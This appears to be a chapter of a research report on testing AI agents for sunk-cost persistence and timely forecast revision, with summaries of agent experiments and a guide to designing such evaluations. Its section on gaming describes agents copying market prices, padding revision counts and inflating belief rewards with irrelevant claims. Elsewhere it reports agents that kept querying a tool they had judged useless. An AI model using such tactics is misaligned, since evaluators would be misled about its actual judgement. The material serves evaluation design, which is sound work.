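To check whether the bonus is the cause, the developer should train two copies of the same model on the same data, one with the bonus and one without, and then test both with evidence of varying strength. Tasks with known probabilities, such as the coin tosses in the previous section, make the justified belief easy to calculate. On yes-or-no questions, the copy rewarded only for accuracy should switch once the new answer is more than 50% likely. If the 0.3 bonus has had its full effect, the copy trained with it will switch only above 65%.

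## Testing agents for sunk-cost behaviour

An agent partway through a long task may get bad news after it has already spent money, tool calls or computing time. The agents in the earlier section on early answers settled before spending much. Whether an agent should continue its task depends only on what its choice can still change. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) states the rule: "Only incremental costs should influence decisions, not sunk costs."

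In the launch example, the agent has spent $6,000 on a campaign that needs $4,000 more. Suppose the finished campaign brings in $15,000 if the product ships on time and nothing if it doesn't. The agent should finish the campaign if

P(ships) × $15,000 > $4,000

which is true whenever the launch is more than about 27% likely. After the delay report the chance is 40%, so finishing returns $6,000 on average and is worth the $4,000. If a second report lowers the chance to 20%, finishing returns only $3,000 and the agent should stop. An agent that continues at 20% to avoid "wasting" the $6,000 loses another $1,000 on average.

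A reward for finishing changes the agent's best choice. If the evaluation adds credit worth $2,000 for a completed campaign, continuing with a 20% chance that the product ships returns $5,000, and the agent does best to finish. The break-even chance of shipping falls from 27% to 13%. With a credit of more than $4,000, the agent should finish even if it is certain that the product won't ship.

### When past work is a good reason to continue

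Past work often lowers the cost of finishing. At a 40% chance of a launch, an agent that has spent nothing shouldn't start the campaign, because it would pay $10,000 for an average return of $6,000. An agent that has already paid the first $6,000 should finish, because it would get the same average return for the remaining $4,000. A fair test for a sunk-cost error therefore compares this agent with one that receives the partly finished campaign for free and has to decide whether to spend the last $4,000. Asking whether the agent would start the same project today can't detect the error, because an agent can be right to finish a project it wouldn't start.

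Past work can also provide information. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues (2007) that the money already spent on an unfinished project is evidence about how much more it will need. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of ten files, each check costs $1 and finding the bug is worth $5. The search would cost $5.50 on average, so it isn't worth starting. After six failed checks, though, only four files are left and the rest of the search would cost $2.50 on average, so it is worth continuing.

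Failures can also be a reason to stop. Suppose half of all search tools are broken, and a working one returns something useful half the time. The first query has a 25% chance of helping. After five useless results in a row, there is only a 3% chance that the tool works and a 1.5% chance that the next query will help. Before judging an agent's persistence, an evaluator has to know whether the failures it saw were a reason to continue or to stop.

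Changing course may also disrupt other people's plans. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) models an agent that can patch a broken plan, make a new one or give up. Patching is best when the damage is small. When the damage is large, the agent should make a new plan, or give up if even a new plan is worth less than the alternative. Tewari, who works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, checked the mathematics numerically but tested no agents.

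The model helps here because it includes a penalty for disrupting other people. Suppose a patched plan is worth 5 less than a new one, and the planning penalty is 1 for patching and 2 for starting afresh. Patching is then worse by 4, before counting the effect on other people. But if the new plan would change 16 steps that other people rely on and the patch only 4, the patch is better whenever the harm to those people is more than 4/12, or about 0.33, per changed step. This harm is a future cost, so counting it is consistent with the sunk-cost rule. If changes inconvenience nobody and planning has no penalty, Tewari's agent makes a new plan after every disruption to its plan, provided that a new plan is worth more than giving up.

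### The experiments behind the tests

Most tests of language models borrow from two studies of people. In Staw's 1976 experiment, business students allocated research money to one of a company's two divisions, learned how it had performed and then allocated more. They put the most money into a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. The effect may not be robust. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists two replications, one that failed and one with mixed results.

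Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just begun selling a faster and cheaper one. If the airline had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to pay for the last 10%. Only 10 of 60 chose to put $1 million into such a plane when the airline had spent nothing on it. In a follow-up, students also gave the plane a higher chance of financial success if the airline had already invested in it (41% against 34%), so past spending may affect beliefs as well as choices.

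The comparison isn't quite fair, because a small final payment completes a $10 million plane in the first version but buys only a $1 million plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer also ran a version in which the new project would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But no group could get a $10 million plane for a small final payment unless it had already paid for the rest. Some of the difference may therefore come from the lower cost of finishing, although the rival's better plane makes every version a poor investment.

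Their field experiment avoids this problem. They randomly charged buyers of season tickets to a university theatre either full price or a discounted price, so that buyers differed in what they had paid but not in what they could gain by attending. Buyers who paid the full $15 used an average of 4.1 tickets for the first five plays, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. The difference was no longer clear in the second half of the season, and the sample was only 54 people. Still, randomly varying the amount spent while holding future payoffs constant is the right design for testing an agent.

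### A language model as an investor

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's task for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials across four studies. In the first study, the model or a fictional predecessor invested $10 million in one of two divisions. The model then received five years of that division's results and split another $20 million between the two.

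| Who chose the division | How it performed | Average share of the new $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Badly | $4.65 million |
| The model | Well | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | $5.18 million |
| A predecessor | Well | $14.19 million |

The top row has the least money, whereas Staw's result would predict the most. The model cut funding to failing divisions, and cut it slightly more when it had made the choice itself. The responsible model was told in its prompt that its job depended on sound judgement, which gave it a reason to cut its losses as well as a reason to defend its choice. This may explain the small difference.

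In the second study, the model advised an executive who had made the original investment. When the division had done badly and the executive proposed putting more money into it, the model did not support the plan in any of 500 trials. The other results are hard to interpret because Barkett and colleagues describe the same percentages both as support for the executive's plan and as support for escalation.

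The third study had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment. When one copy made the decision and the other only advised, they escalated in 46% of 249 trials. When they decided as equals, they escalated in 99% of 251 trials. Every trial involved a failing division that the model was responsible for, so there is no comparison with a successful or inherited one. The reported allocations are also inconsistent. The two groups reportedly gave one division an average of 46% and 99% of the money, but the average for all trials is 49%, which is impossible with groups of nearly equal size. The two group averages match the escalation rates exactly, so they may be a copying error.

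The fourth study combined several pressures. The model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model allocated an average of 69% of a $50 million budget to the division, and at least 60% in nearly every trial. But the character also had a financial stake in the division through stock options. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, not with a version of the story without the pressures or the past investment. The study therefore shows that a detailed role can make the model favour a declining division, but not that past spending was the reason.

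The model's familiarity with a famous vignette may also affect the results. The prompts in the first two studies followed Staw's case closely, down to a first investment in 1967, and o4-mini's training data probably included many descriptions of the experiment and its lesson. The model could recognise the case and give the textbook answer, yet still persist with a failing approach halfway through a programming job. Recall could also increase escalation, because the prompt in the fourth study described the character as a leader confronting sunk costs, and the model may have reproduced the familiar story. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothetical task may bring out different reasoning from a real one, but they didn't test whether the model recognised the case. Changing the industry, dates and figures would help, but a better test would give the agent a task on which it has already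 spent real effort.

### Search agents on a dead end

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) comes closer to this with a search task about fictional people and organisations, which a model can't have memorised. One question asks which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. A chain of four documents leads to the answer, but another chain, about the event's organising committee, doesn't lead to it.

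Before the agent started, the researchers filled its history with 0, 2, 5 or 10 search steps along the dead end, formatted as if the agent had taken them. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own, however long the history was. The researchers counted a switch if at least one of the agent's searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain. As a control, other runs began with ten searches of the same length about unrelated documents.

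In a separate arm, the agent did the unproductive work itself. The researchers rigged its first five searches to favour the dead end, then let it search freely with the rest of its 12 calls. The last two columns of the table show how many runs reached a free search and how many of those switched.

| Model | Switched after ten unrelated steps | Switched after ten dead-end steps | Own work: reached a free search | Own work: switched if it did |
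|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96% | 59% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% | 59% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93% | 39% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92% | 63% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% | 99% | 85% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 83% | 24% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 24% | 13% | 96% |
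| Claude Fable 5 | not run | not run | 49% | 81% |

With no history, all nine models tested always switched. Most still did so after ten steps on the dead end, and only Qwen3-Next usually stayed. It already switched far less often after two steps. The measure is lenient because it counts an agent as having switched even if it makes one productive search and then returns to the dead end.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on who did the earlier work. In another comparison, the researchers presented the dead-end steps as notes and told the agent either that it had written them or that a previous assistant had. Switching rates differed by three percentage points or less for nine of the ten models. Qwen3-Next switched eight points less often when told the notes were another assistant's, but that difference could be due to chance. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, Gemma held on to a visible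 answer only when the answer was its own.

The instructions may account for part of the effect. The dead-end history ended with a request to continue "from where you left off", which an obedient agent would follow by searching further along the dead end. An agent with a history of unrelated searches had no particular line of search to continue. The dead-end steps also didn't clearly show that the route was hopeless, so a few more searches along it may have been reasonable.

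The arm with the agent's own work avoids the invented history, but its results are harder to interpret. Many agents answered before they reached a free search, and those that continued may have been the ones most willing to try something else. Qwen3-Next switched in 96% of the cases where it could, but there were only 25 such cases. No control group did five rigged but unrelated searches, so the lower switching rates for some models don't measure a sunk-cost effect.

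### Agents that keep querying a broken source

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varied the value of stopping, which neither study above did, in a task where a search tool fails. Agents had eight actions, including the final answer, to answer a question that required two facts. For some questions, the researchers replaced every search result with an unrelated paragraph. For others, the tool recovered after one to three failures, so giving up immediately was not always right.

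After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result had been useful. They asked in a copy of the conversation so that the question could not influence the run. Agents called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and then answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it answered 114 correctly.

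The basic prompt gave the agents little reason to stop, because it mentioned neither the limit on actions nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore added information or incentives and measured whether agents stopped *because* useless results had accumulated. They compared decisions at the same step between cases where the agent had judged every result so far useless and cases where it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The table shows how much more often agents answered in the first case. A positive number means that stopping was tied to the run of useless results. Agents that stopped based only on the number of steps taken would score zero, and a negative number can mean that the agent sensibly answered after finding something useful.

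| What the researchers added | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and the action budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission, the budget and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Permission and a stated rule: answer after five useless results in a row | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
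| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| The same rule, enforced by software | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Stating the budget made the three smaller models answer, but mostly on the last possible action. Searching carried no penalty, so they lost nothing by waiting. Doubling the budget to 16 actions led these models to move their answers to the sixteenth and make about twice as many calls to a broken tool, without improving their success rate.

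The agents had a reason to stop sooner, because each call deducted 0.05 points from their score and a correct answer added 1. After five useless results, an agent could search at most twice more before its last action. It would lose 0.10 points by doing so, so the two searches would raise its expected score only if they raised its chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the main experiment they couldn't do that, because a tool that had failed five times in a row never recovered, although the agents didn't know this.

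The effect of the price is the difference between the rows with and without it. It was close to zero for the three smaller models. When the tool was broken, they still gave most of their answers at the deadline, and their average score after subtracting the price of calls changed by at most about 0.01. Qwen3-32B seemed to follow the evidence slightly more with the price, but that effect disappeared when the researchers compared only questions with the same pattern of failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question when its prompt included the price, however it had judged the results. The price may not have caused this change, because the prompt also included the budget and permission to answer from memory, and the researchers didn't test the model with those but not the price.

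Stating the rule only partly worked for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5. To test whether the agents were losing track, the researchers wrote each agent's own judgement and a running count into its context at every step, and asked it to weigh continuing against answering. The smaller models still didn't stop based on the count.

In the last row, the software removed the search tool once the agent had judged five results in a row useless. The positive numbers in that row follow from the design, but the effect on success does not. Across all the failure patterns, Haiku's success rate rose from 50% to 60%, and the open models gained between 3 and 6 percentage points. However, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded more often with the stated budget alone (33%) than with the removal rule (24%). In a test where the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by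 21 points because it removed the tool just before the tool began to work.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule had made it stop.

### Four causes of the same behaviour

Suppose the launch agent keeps paying for its campaign after the chance of a launch has fallen to 20%, with no reward for finishing. Sunk cost is one possible cause. Other possible causes are that the agent lost track of the evidence, followed an instruction to persist, or continued the pattern of a long context full of campaign work. An evaluator can tell these causes apart by changing one factor at a time.

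| Possible cause | What to change | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | The amount already spent, with the same evidence and the same cost to finish | The agent continues more often after spending more |
| Poor tracking of evidence | Whether the prompt includes an accurate summary of the evidence and the current odds | The agent stops once it has the summary |
| Instructions to persist | The wording about continuing or finishing | The agent stops when the wording is neutral |
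| A long context full of the old plan | Whether the agent sees the full history or a short account of the same facts | The agent stops when the history is gone |

None of the three experiments on models isolates sunk cost, because none varied the amount spent while holding everything else fixed. In Barkett and colleagues' simplest task, responsibility for a failed investment slightly reduced further spending. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each further useless result changed the smaller agents' chance of answering by only one or two percentage points. The agents failed to respond to evidence, but there is little sign that they became more reluctant to stop as their effort grew. When they had a slower backup tool, two of the models also left the broken tool at the first useless result, which suggests that they had lacked an alternative. A direct test would be to tell the launch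 agent that it had spent either $600 or $6,000, with $4,000 still to pay in both cases.

An agent can fail at any of several steps in tracking evidence. Xiao and Yu found a failure at an early step in another part of their study, where a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches then found a document with contrary evidence in only 21% of runs, down from 76% without the suggestion. No effort had gone into the wrong answer, so sunk cost can't explain this. MiniMax M2.5, which always left the dead end, failed at a later step. Among the runs in which it opened a document contradicting the user, it still gave an answer that appeared to adopt the user's suggestion 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' agents failed at an even later step, since they judged the results correctly and had the count available but did not act on it.

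Sometimes there is little visible evidence that a run will fail. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied small agents that often carried on with crafting and shopping tasks they would eventually fail. In the first round, a monitor that used only the agents' behaviour was barely better than chance at predicting failure, and it became useful around the third or fourth. A monitor that used their internal activations could often predict failure from the first round. This doesn't show that the agents could have used that information themselves, so an evaluator shouldn't count early persistence as an error merely because the run later failed.

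Instructions are the easiest cause to test and the easiest to overlook. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop earlier but barely affected the other two small models, so the same wording can affect one agent and not another. Xiao and Yu could replace their request to continue with a plain request to answer the question, to check how much of their result came from that request.

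The length of the context matters less than its content. For Qwen3-Next, ten unrelated steps lowered switching by 13 percentage points, and replacing them with dead-end steps lowered it by another 64. But a model might keep searching along a dead end because its context is full of similar searches, without giving weight to the effort already spent. To distinguish this from sunk-cost behaviour, an evaluator could remove the transcript and tell the agent only what it has learned, what it has spent and what continuing would require. If the agent then stops, and stops equally often whether it is told it has spent a lot or a little, the transcript was the more likely cause of its persistence.

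## Building an evaluation that rewards timely revision

The number of times an agent revises its forecast is a poor measure of its judgement, because it can revise too early, too late or for no reason. A test of revision must therefore compare each forecast with the one that the evidence supported that day. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Fix the date on which each piece of evidence becomes available, before running any agent. The date of an official announcement may be too late. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country a health body would review alongside the United States at a measles meeting in April 2026. The official notice named Mexico in January, but GPT-5.5 judged that public evidence had already pointed to Mexico in November. An agent that moved in November would have appeared to move two months too early.
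2. Include questions, and periods within questions, in which nothing relevant changes. If silence is itself informative, as when no delay report appears, the reference forecast should drift accordingly.
3. Set a reference for the justified belief on every date.
4. Let the agent revise until the scheduled close, and check that the software records the new forecast.
5. Fix the time weights in advance, so that they can't depend on the answer.
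6. State the scoring rule and the weights to the model, without advice on when to update. Otherwise the test also measures how well the model follows that advice.
7. Report accuracy, delay and needless movement separately.

### Four agents over ten days

Suppose a question is open for ten days. The evidence supports 30% on days 1 to 5 and 80% on days 6 to 10. Four agents start at 30%, and three later move to 80%. An agent is 50 points off on each day its forecast doesn't match the evidence, so by the formula given earlier its excess loss is 0.25 times the share of the weight on those days.

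| Agent | Equal weights | Rising (wₜ = t) | Falling (wₜ = 11 − t) | Last day only | First day only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely (moves on day 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holder (never moves) | 0.125 | 0.182 | 0.068 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Late (moves on day 9) | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumpy (moves on day 3) | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |

No agent outscores the timely one, but all four tie if only the first day is scored, and only the holder differs from the rest if only the last day is scored. If every day has equal weight, the late and jumpy agents tie. Weights that rise over time favour the jumpy agent and weights that fall favour the late one, so a designer who ranks the two by a single score decides which fault is worse by choosing the weights.

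Measuring delay and needless movement separately avoids this. Delay can be the number of days an agent takes to move at least halfway to the new justified forecast. Needless movement can be the total distance the agent moves away from the justified forecast.

| Agent | Excess loss, equal weights | Delay | Needless movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | 0 | 0 days | 0 points |
| Holder | 0.125 | never moves | 0 points |
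| Late | 0.075 | 3 days | 0 points |
| Jumpy | 0.075 | 0 days | 50 points |

These results also depend on which questions the designer includes. If 30% is the right forecast on day 3, forecasts for some similar questions must later fall. For example, one in three might rise to 80% while the other two fall to 5%, which averages 30%. If the designer keeps only the questions whose forecasts rose, the event happens in 80% of them. The jumpy agent then beats the timely one by 0.075 under equal weights, so the test would reward guessing which way the news will go.

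Existing benchmarks can have a similar problem. To build HINDCAST, Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which an automated check found strong evidence in the archive for the answer that turned out to be right. This makes sense for testing whether searching helps, but it tends to remove questions on which the evidence was misleading, so an agent that over-reacts to evidence would look better than it should.

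### What a charge for movement does

A designer might try to discourage erratic forecasts by penalizing every change. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 per unit of probability, so a move from 30% to 80% adds 0.1 to the score. The first forecast carries no penalty.

| Agent | Equal weights | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Holder | 0.125 | 0.182 | 0.068 |
| Late | 0.175 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
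| Jumpy | 0.175 | 0.155 | 0.195 |
| Best single move on day 6 | 0.080 (to 60%) | 0.086 (to 66%) | 0.063 (to 43%) |

Under falling weights, the holder now scores better than the timely agent. The late agent, which misses the news on day 6 and notices it on day 9, scores worse than the holder under all three sets of weights. By day 9, correcting the forecast improves the score by less than the charge, so the late agent would do better to leave its forecast wrong.

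The charge also makes it unprofitable to report the justified forecast in full. An agent that moves on day 6 does best to stop short of 80% by

charge per unit / (2 × share of the weight still to come)

With equal weights this is 0.2 / (2 × 0.5), or 20 points, so the best report is 60%. An agent that reports 60% has responded correctly to a score that is no longer proper, though an evaluator might think it under-reacted. Penalizing the squared size of each move has a similar effect.

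A fixed penalty for each revision is less harmful. It makes small revisions not worth reporting, as calculated earlier, but an agent that does revise has no reason to report only part of the change in its belief. A designer should set the penalty to match a real burden, such as computing time or disruption to people who rely on the forecast. If the first forecast carries no penalty, the designer also has to score the days before it, or agents can avoid the penalty by delaying that forecast.

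If revising a forecast imposes no real burden, the evaluation does not need an extra penalty for revision. The Brier score already penalises needless changes to a forecast, and it is better to report those changes separately than to include them in the reward.

### Where the justified forecast comes from

Simulated worlds give the most reliable reference for what an agent should believe, because the designer knows how the evidence relates to the answer. In one task from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, the agent should assign a 50% probability to each of cups 2 and 4, wherever the cylinder really is. The researchers used such probabilities to reward each step in training. Guessing at this point earned about −7 whether or not the guess was right, while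 lifting another cup earned about 0.

Every observation in these worlds is certain, so an answer that has been ruled out never becomes possible again. A test of revision needs noisy evidence. For example, if a sensor is right 80% of the time, one reading raises a belief from 50% to 80%, and two contrary readings then lower it to 20%, so an agent that committed after the first reading would have to reverse itself.

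Market prices can serve as a reference for real questions, but traders may know things the agent can't find. Goel and colleagues suggest that GPT 5.5 lagged slightly behind Polymarket on one question because their news archive had no social media posts. If a post moves the price on day 60 and the first article appears on day 61, an agent that updates its forecast on day 61 isn't late. The designer should measure delay from the first document the agent could have read.

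Expert panels can read the same documents as the agent, but a designer has to collect their forecasts at more than one point. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. Their answers can't show when a forecast should have changed. A designer could show one group of experts the evidence up to day 5 and another group the evidence up to day 6, so that nobody in the second group has an earlier answer to defend.

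Some checks work without a reference. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moves one piece of evidence to different positions in an otherwise identical prompt, which shouldn't change the final belief. It also pairs a supporting finding with a matching opposing one and compares their joint effect with their separate effects. Models with good forecasts overall did not necessarily pass. But an agent that ignores all evidence passes both checks, just as it gets a perfect Martingale Score, so these checks can't replace a reference.

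### How often to ask, and what asking does

An evaluator can't measure delay more finely than the gap between forecasts. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues set the number of forecast dates at about the square root of the number of days available, limited to between 3 and 10. A 100-day question gets 10 dates, so the test may miss a delay of a week. They also favour dates when the market moved or a lot of news appeared. This saves money but leaves fewer quiet dates as controls, and an agent trained on such a schedule could learn that being asked signals news. Asking at regular intervals avoids this.

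Asking again can also change an answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that adding the words "Please answer this question:" changed 1% to 4% of answers. Asking whether the model was sure changed 4.5% of DeepSeek R1's answers and 31% of a Gemini reasoning model's. A test should therefore include repeated requests, in the same words, that add no new information, and compare how much answers change after those requests with how much they change after new information.

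The request can also affect later answers if it stays in the conversation. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) avoided this by repeating the original question after each turn and leaving the repeated question and its reply out of the conversation history.

When a model gives an unusable answer, the designer should keep its previous forecast and report the failure separately. In Forecast-Dojo, 19% of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were unusable when it had search tools but no notebook, and the researchers replaced them with equal probabilities for every outcome. This is reasonable for an accuracy score, but in a test of revision each replacement could look like a sudden loss of confidence.

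### How agents can game the test

The easiest way to look timely is to copy a market price. An agent that checks the price every morning will usually revise its forecast when news arrives, even if it never reads the news. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before each forecast is due. Dominus calculates that submitting this price unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

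As Dominus notes, forecasts that resemble the price don't prove that a model copied it. A designer can withhold prices, remove articles that quote them and publish the score of a baseline that only copies the price. That baseline should also appear in the table of delays, because an agent that reacts no faster or better hasn't shown that it can interpret news.

Agents can also exploit a reward for the number of updates. Moving from 70% to 71% and back every other day produces a long record of revisions and worsens the Brier score by only 0.0001 on the days at 71%. Rewards for written beliefs have a similar weakness. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains a model to keep a list of claims about its surroundings, and one of the five parts of its reward is

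(new facts recorded / all new facts) × (1 − outdated claims / all claims)

An agent that records two of three new facts and leaves one outdated claim in a list of ten scores 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.60. This part of the reward penalises failing to drop a contradicted belief. But the agent could raise its score to 0.66 by adding 90 irrelevant true claims, so the designer should calculate the share of outdated claims using only claims that bear on the task.

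If agents can choose their questions, they can avoid the ones that require judgement. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if it knows the probability exactly. Requiring a forecast on every question from the first day prevents this.

Competition for a single prize encourages exaggerated revisions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and a rival reports 90%. Honestly reporting 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, so the forecaster estimates a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% raises that estimate to 80%, because it wins if the event happens. For a single question, Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which a better score relative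 to the other forecasters gives a higher chance of winning, so honesty maximises that chance. For several independent questions, they hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A developer who keeps only the top-ranked agent creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

### Keeping the future out of a replay

In a replay, information from after the simulated date can reach an agent in two ways. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls these feature leakage, when the inputs contain later information, and parametric leakage, when the model's training data include the outcome.

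Goel and colleagues found an example of feature leakage when they tried a commercial search service with a date filter. An agent working on a simulated date of 30 January 2026 searched for favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. The service returned a page dated 9 January that already listed the medallists from the race on 8 February. Someone had evidently edited the page after the race without changing its date. An agent that switched to the right answer after reading this page would seem to overreact when compared with a reference forecast, but would score very well against the outcome, even though it had only read the result.

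Goel and colleagues therefore used an archive of saved news pages and blocked access to the live web. HINDCAST checks the creation time of every post and comment, whichever tool the agent uses to reach it. Designers can also search their own archive for each answer in material dated before the answer became known.

Parametric leakage, where a model's training data reveals the outcome, can look like a failure to update. If the training data showed that the product shipped, the model may stay at 95% after the delay report, and its final score will be better as a result. The main protection is to use events from after the training data ends. Evaluators can also run the model without search tools, because unusually accurate forecasts under those conditions suggest that it memorized the answers.

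### The experiment that is still missing

No published study of forecast revision appears to have varied only the incentive while keeping the model, questions and evidence the same, but several come close.

Two studies varied a stated incentive. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematics problems with prompts that promised praise for either caution or confidence. The model hedged in 13% to 17% of runs when promised praise for caution and in 4% when promised praise for confidence. Accuracy was the same at medium reasoning effort and differed by three answers out of 24 at high effort. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models made predictions over four rounds. Their accuracy rose by 12 percentage points when they bet from a balance and by 2.9 points when they didn't. The balance also fell after each wrong prediction, so the feedback changed along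 with the incentive. Neither study measured how far a model moved when new evidence arrived.

Sin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a trained reward affects *when* a model commits. They trained three models that read images and text, using either a reward for the final answer or a reward based on the justified belief at each step. The table compares the original models with those trained using the second reward.

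| Measure | Original models | Trained on the justified belief |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes answered with enough evidence, on three benchmarks | 8%, 0.4% and 36% | 51%, 12% and 74% |
| Answered at steps with too little evidence, while their own written belief still listed several answers | 3% to 68% | 0.1% to 2.2% |

With the two standard training methods the researchers tested, models rewarded for the final answer were less accurate on average than the original models. But the task ended once a model answered, so no model could revise its answer. The step-by-step reward also gave the models more feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive.

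Other studies do train models to change their answers. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training models only to resist wrong suggestions destroyed their ability to accept correct ones, while training them only to accept suggestions generally made them worse at resisting. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. Tan and colleagues compared resist-only and balanced training on Llama-3.1-8B and also found that only balanced training improved both abilities. Before training, the model accepted 99% of correct suggestions on a multi-subject exam, but it also abandoned 97% of its correct answers when given misleading suggestions, so a test that measured only openness would have rated it almost perfect.

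These are the closest precedents for a trained incentive that makes a model stubborn. However, the training examples changed along with the behaviour they rewarded, and each persuasive message named an answer, so the experiments don't show how a model would weigh a dated report that names no answer.

The missing experiment could use many variants of the ten-day question, in which the evidence rises, falls or stays the same. The table shows the day 6 forecast that would give an agent the best expected score under each of five scoring rules, if no more evidence is due.

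| Scoring rule | Best forecast on day 6 |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, no charge | 80% |
| Falling weights, no charge | 80% |
| Equal weights, charge of 0.2 per unit | 60% |
| Falling weights, charge of 0.2 per unit | 43% |
| First day only, charge of 0.2 per unit | 30% |

The comparison between the top two rows is especially useful. Falling weights alone don't reward holding back, so a model that moves to 80% under equal weights but only to 60% under falling weights has become reluctant to revise.

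In the version that states the scoring rule, researchers should keep the prompt identical except for the rule's numbers, and add one group that sees no scoring rule and another that sees neutral text of the same length. Mehta and Datta also compared their commitment instruction, described earlier, with no added text. The instruction's effect in that comparison was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so comparing it only with neutral text could have misled them.

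For the trained version, researchers should train several copies of the model under each rule, because training runs can differ by chance, and then test every copy on new questions without mentioning a score. If the copies trained with a penalty for revising still move too little, training has created a lasting habit, but if they move to 80%, they had only been responding to the stated rule.

The evaluation should also vary the strength of the evidence. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) is a theoretical study of experts who gain reputation by repeating themselves. It finds that a reward for accuracy makes them less inclined to repeat a forecast when the later evidence is stronger, and more inclined to when the evidence for the first forecast is stronger. An incentive that increases revision in both cases therefore does not reward accuracy.

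The experiment doesn't have to be large. If the difference between a model's moves under two rules has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, about 125 questions would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points.
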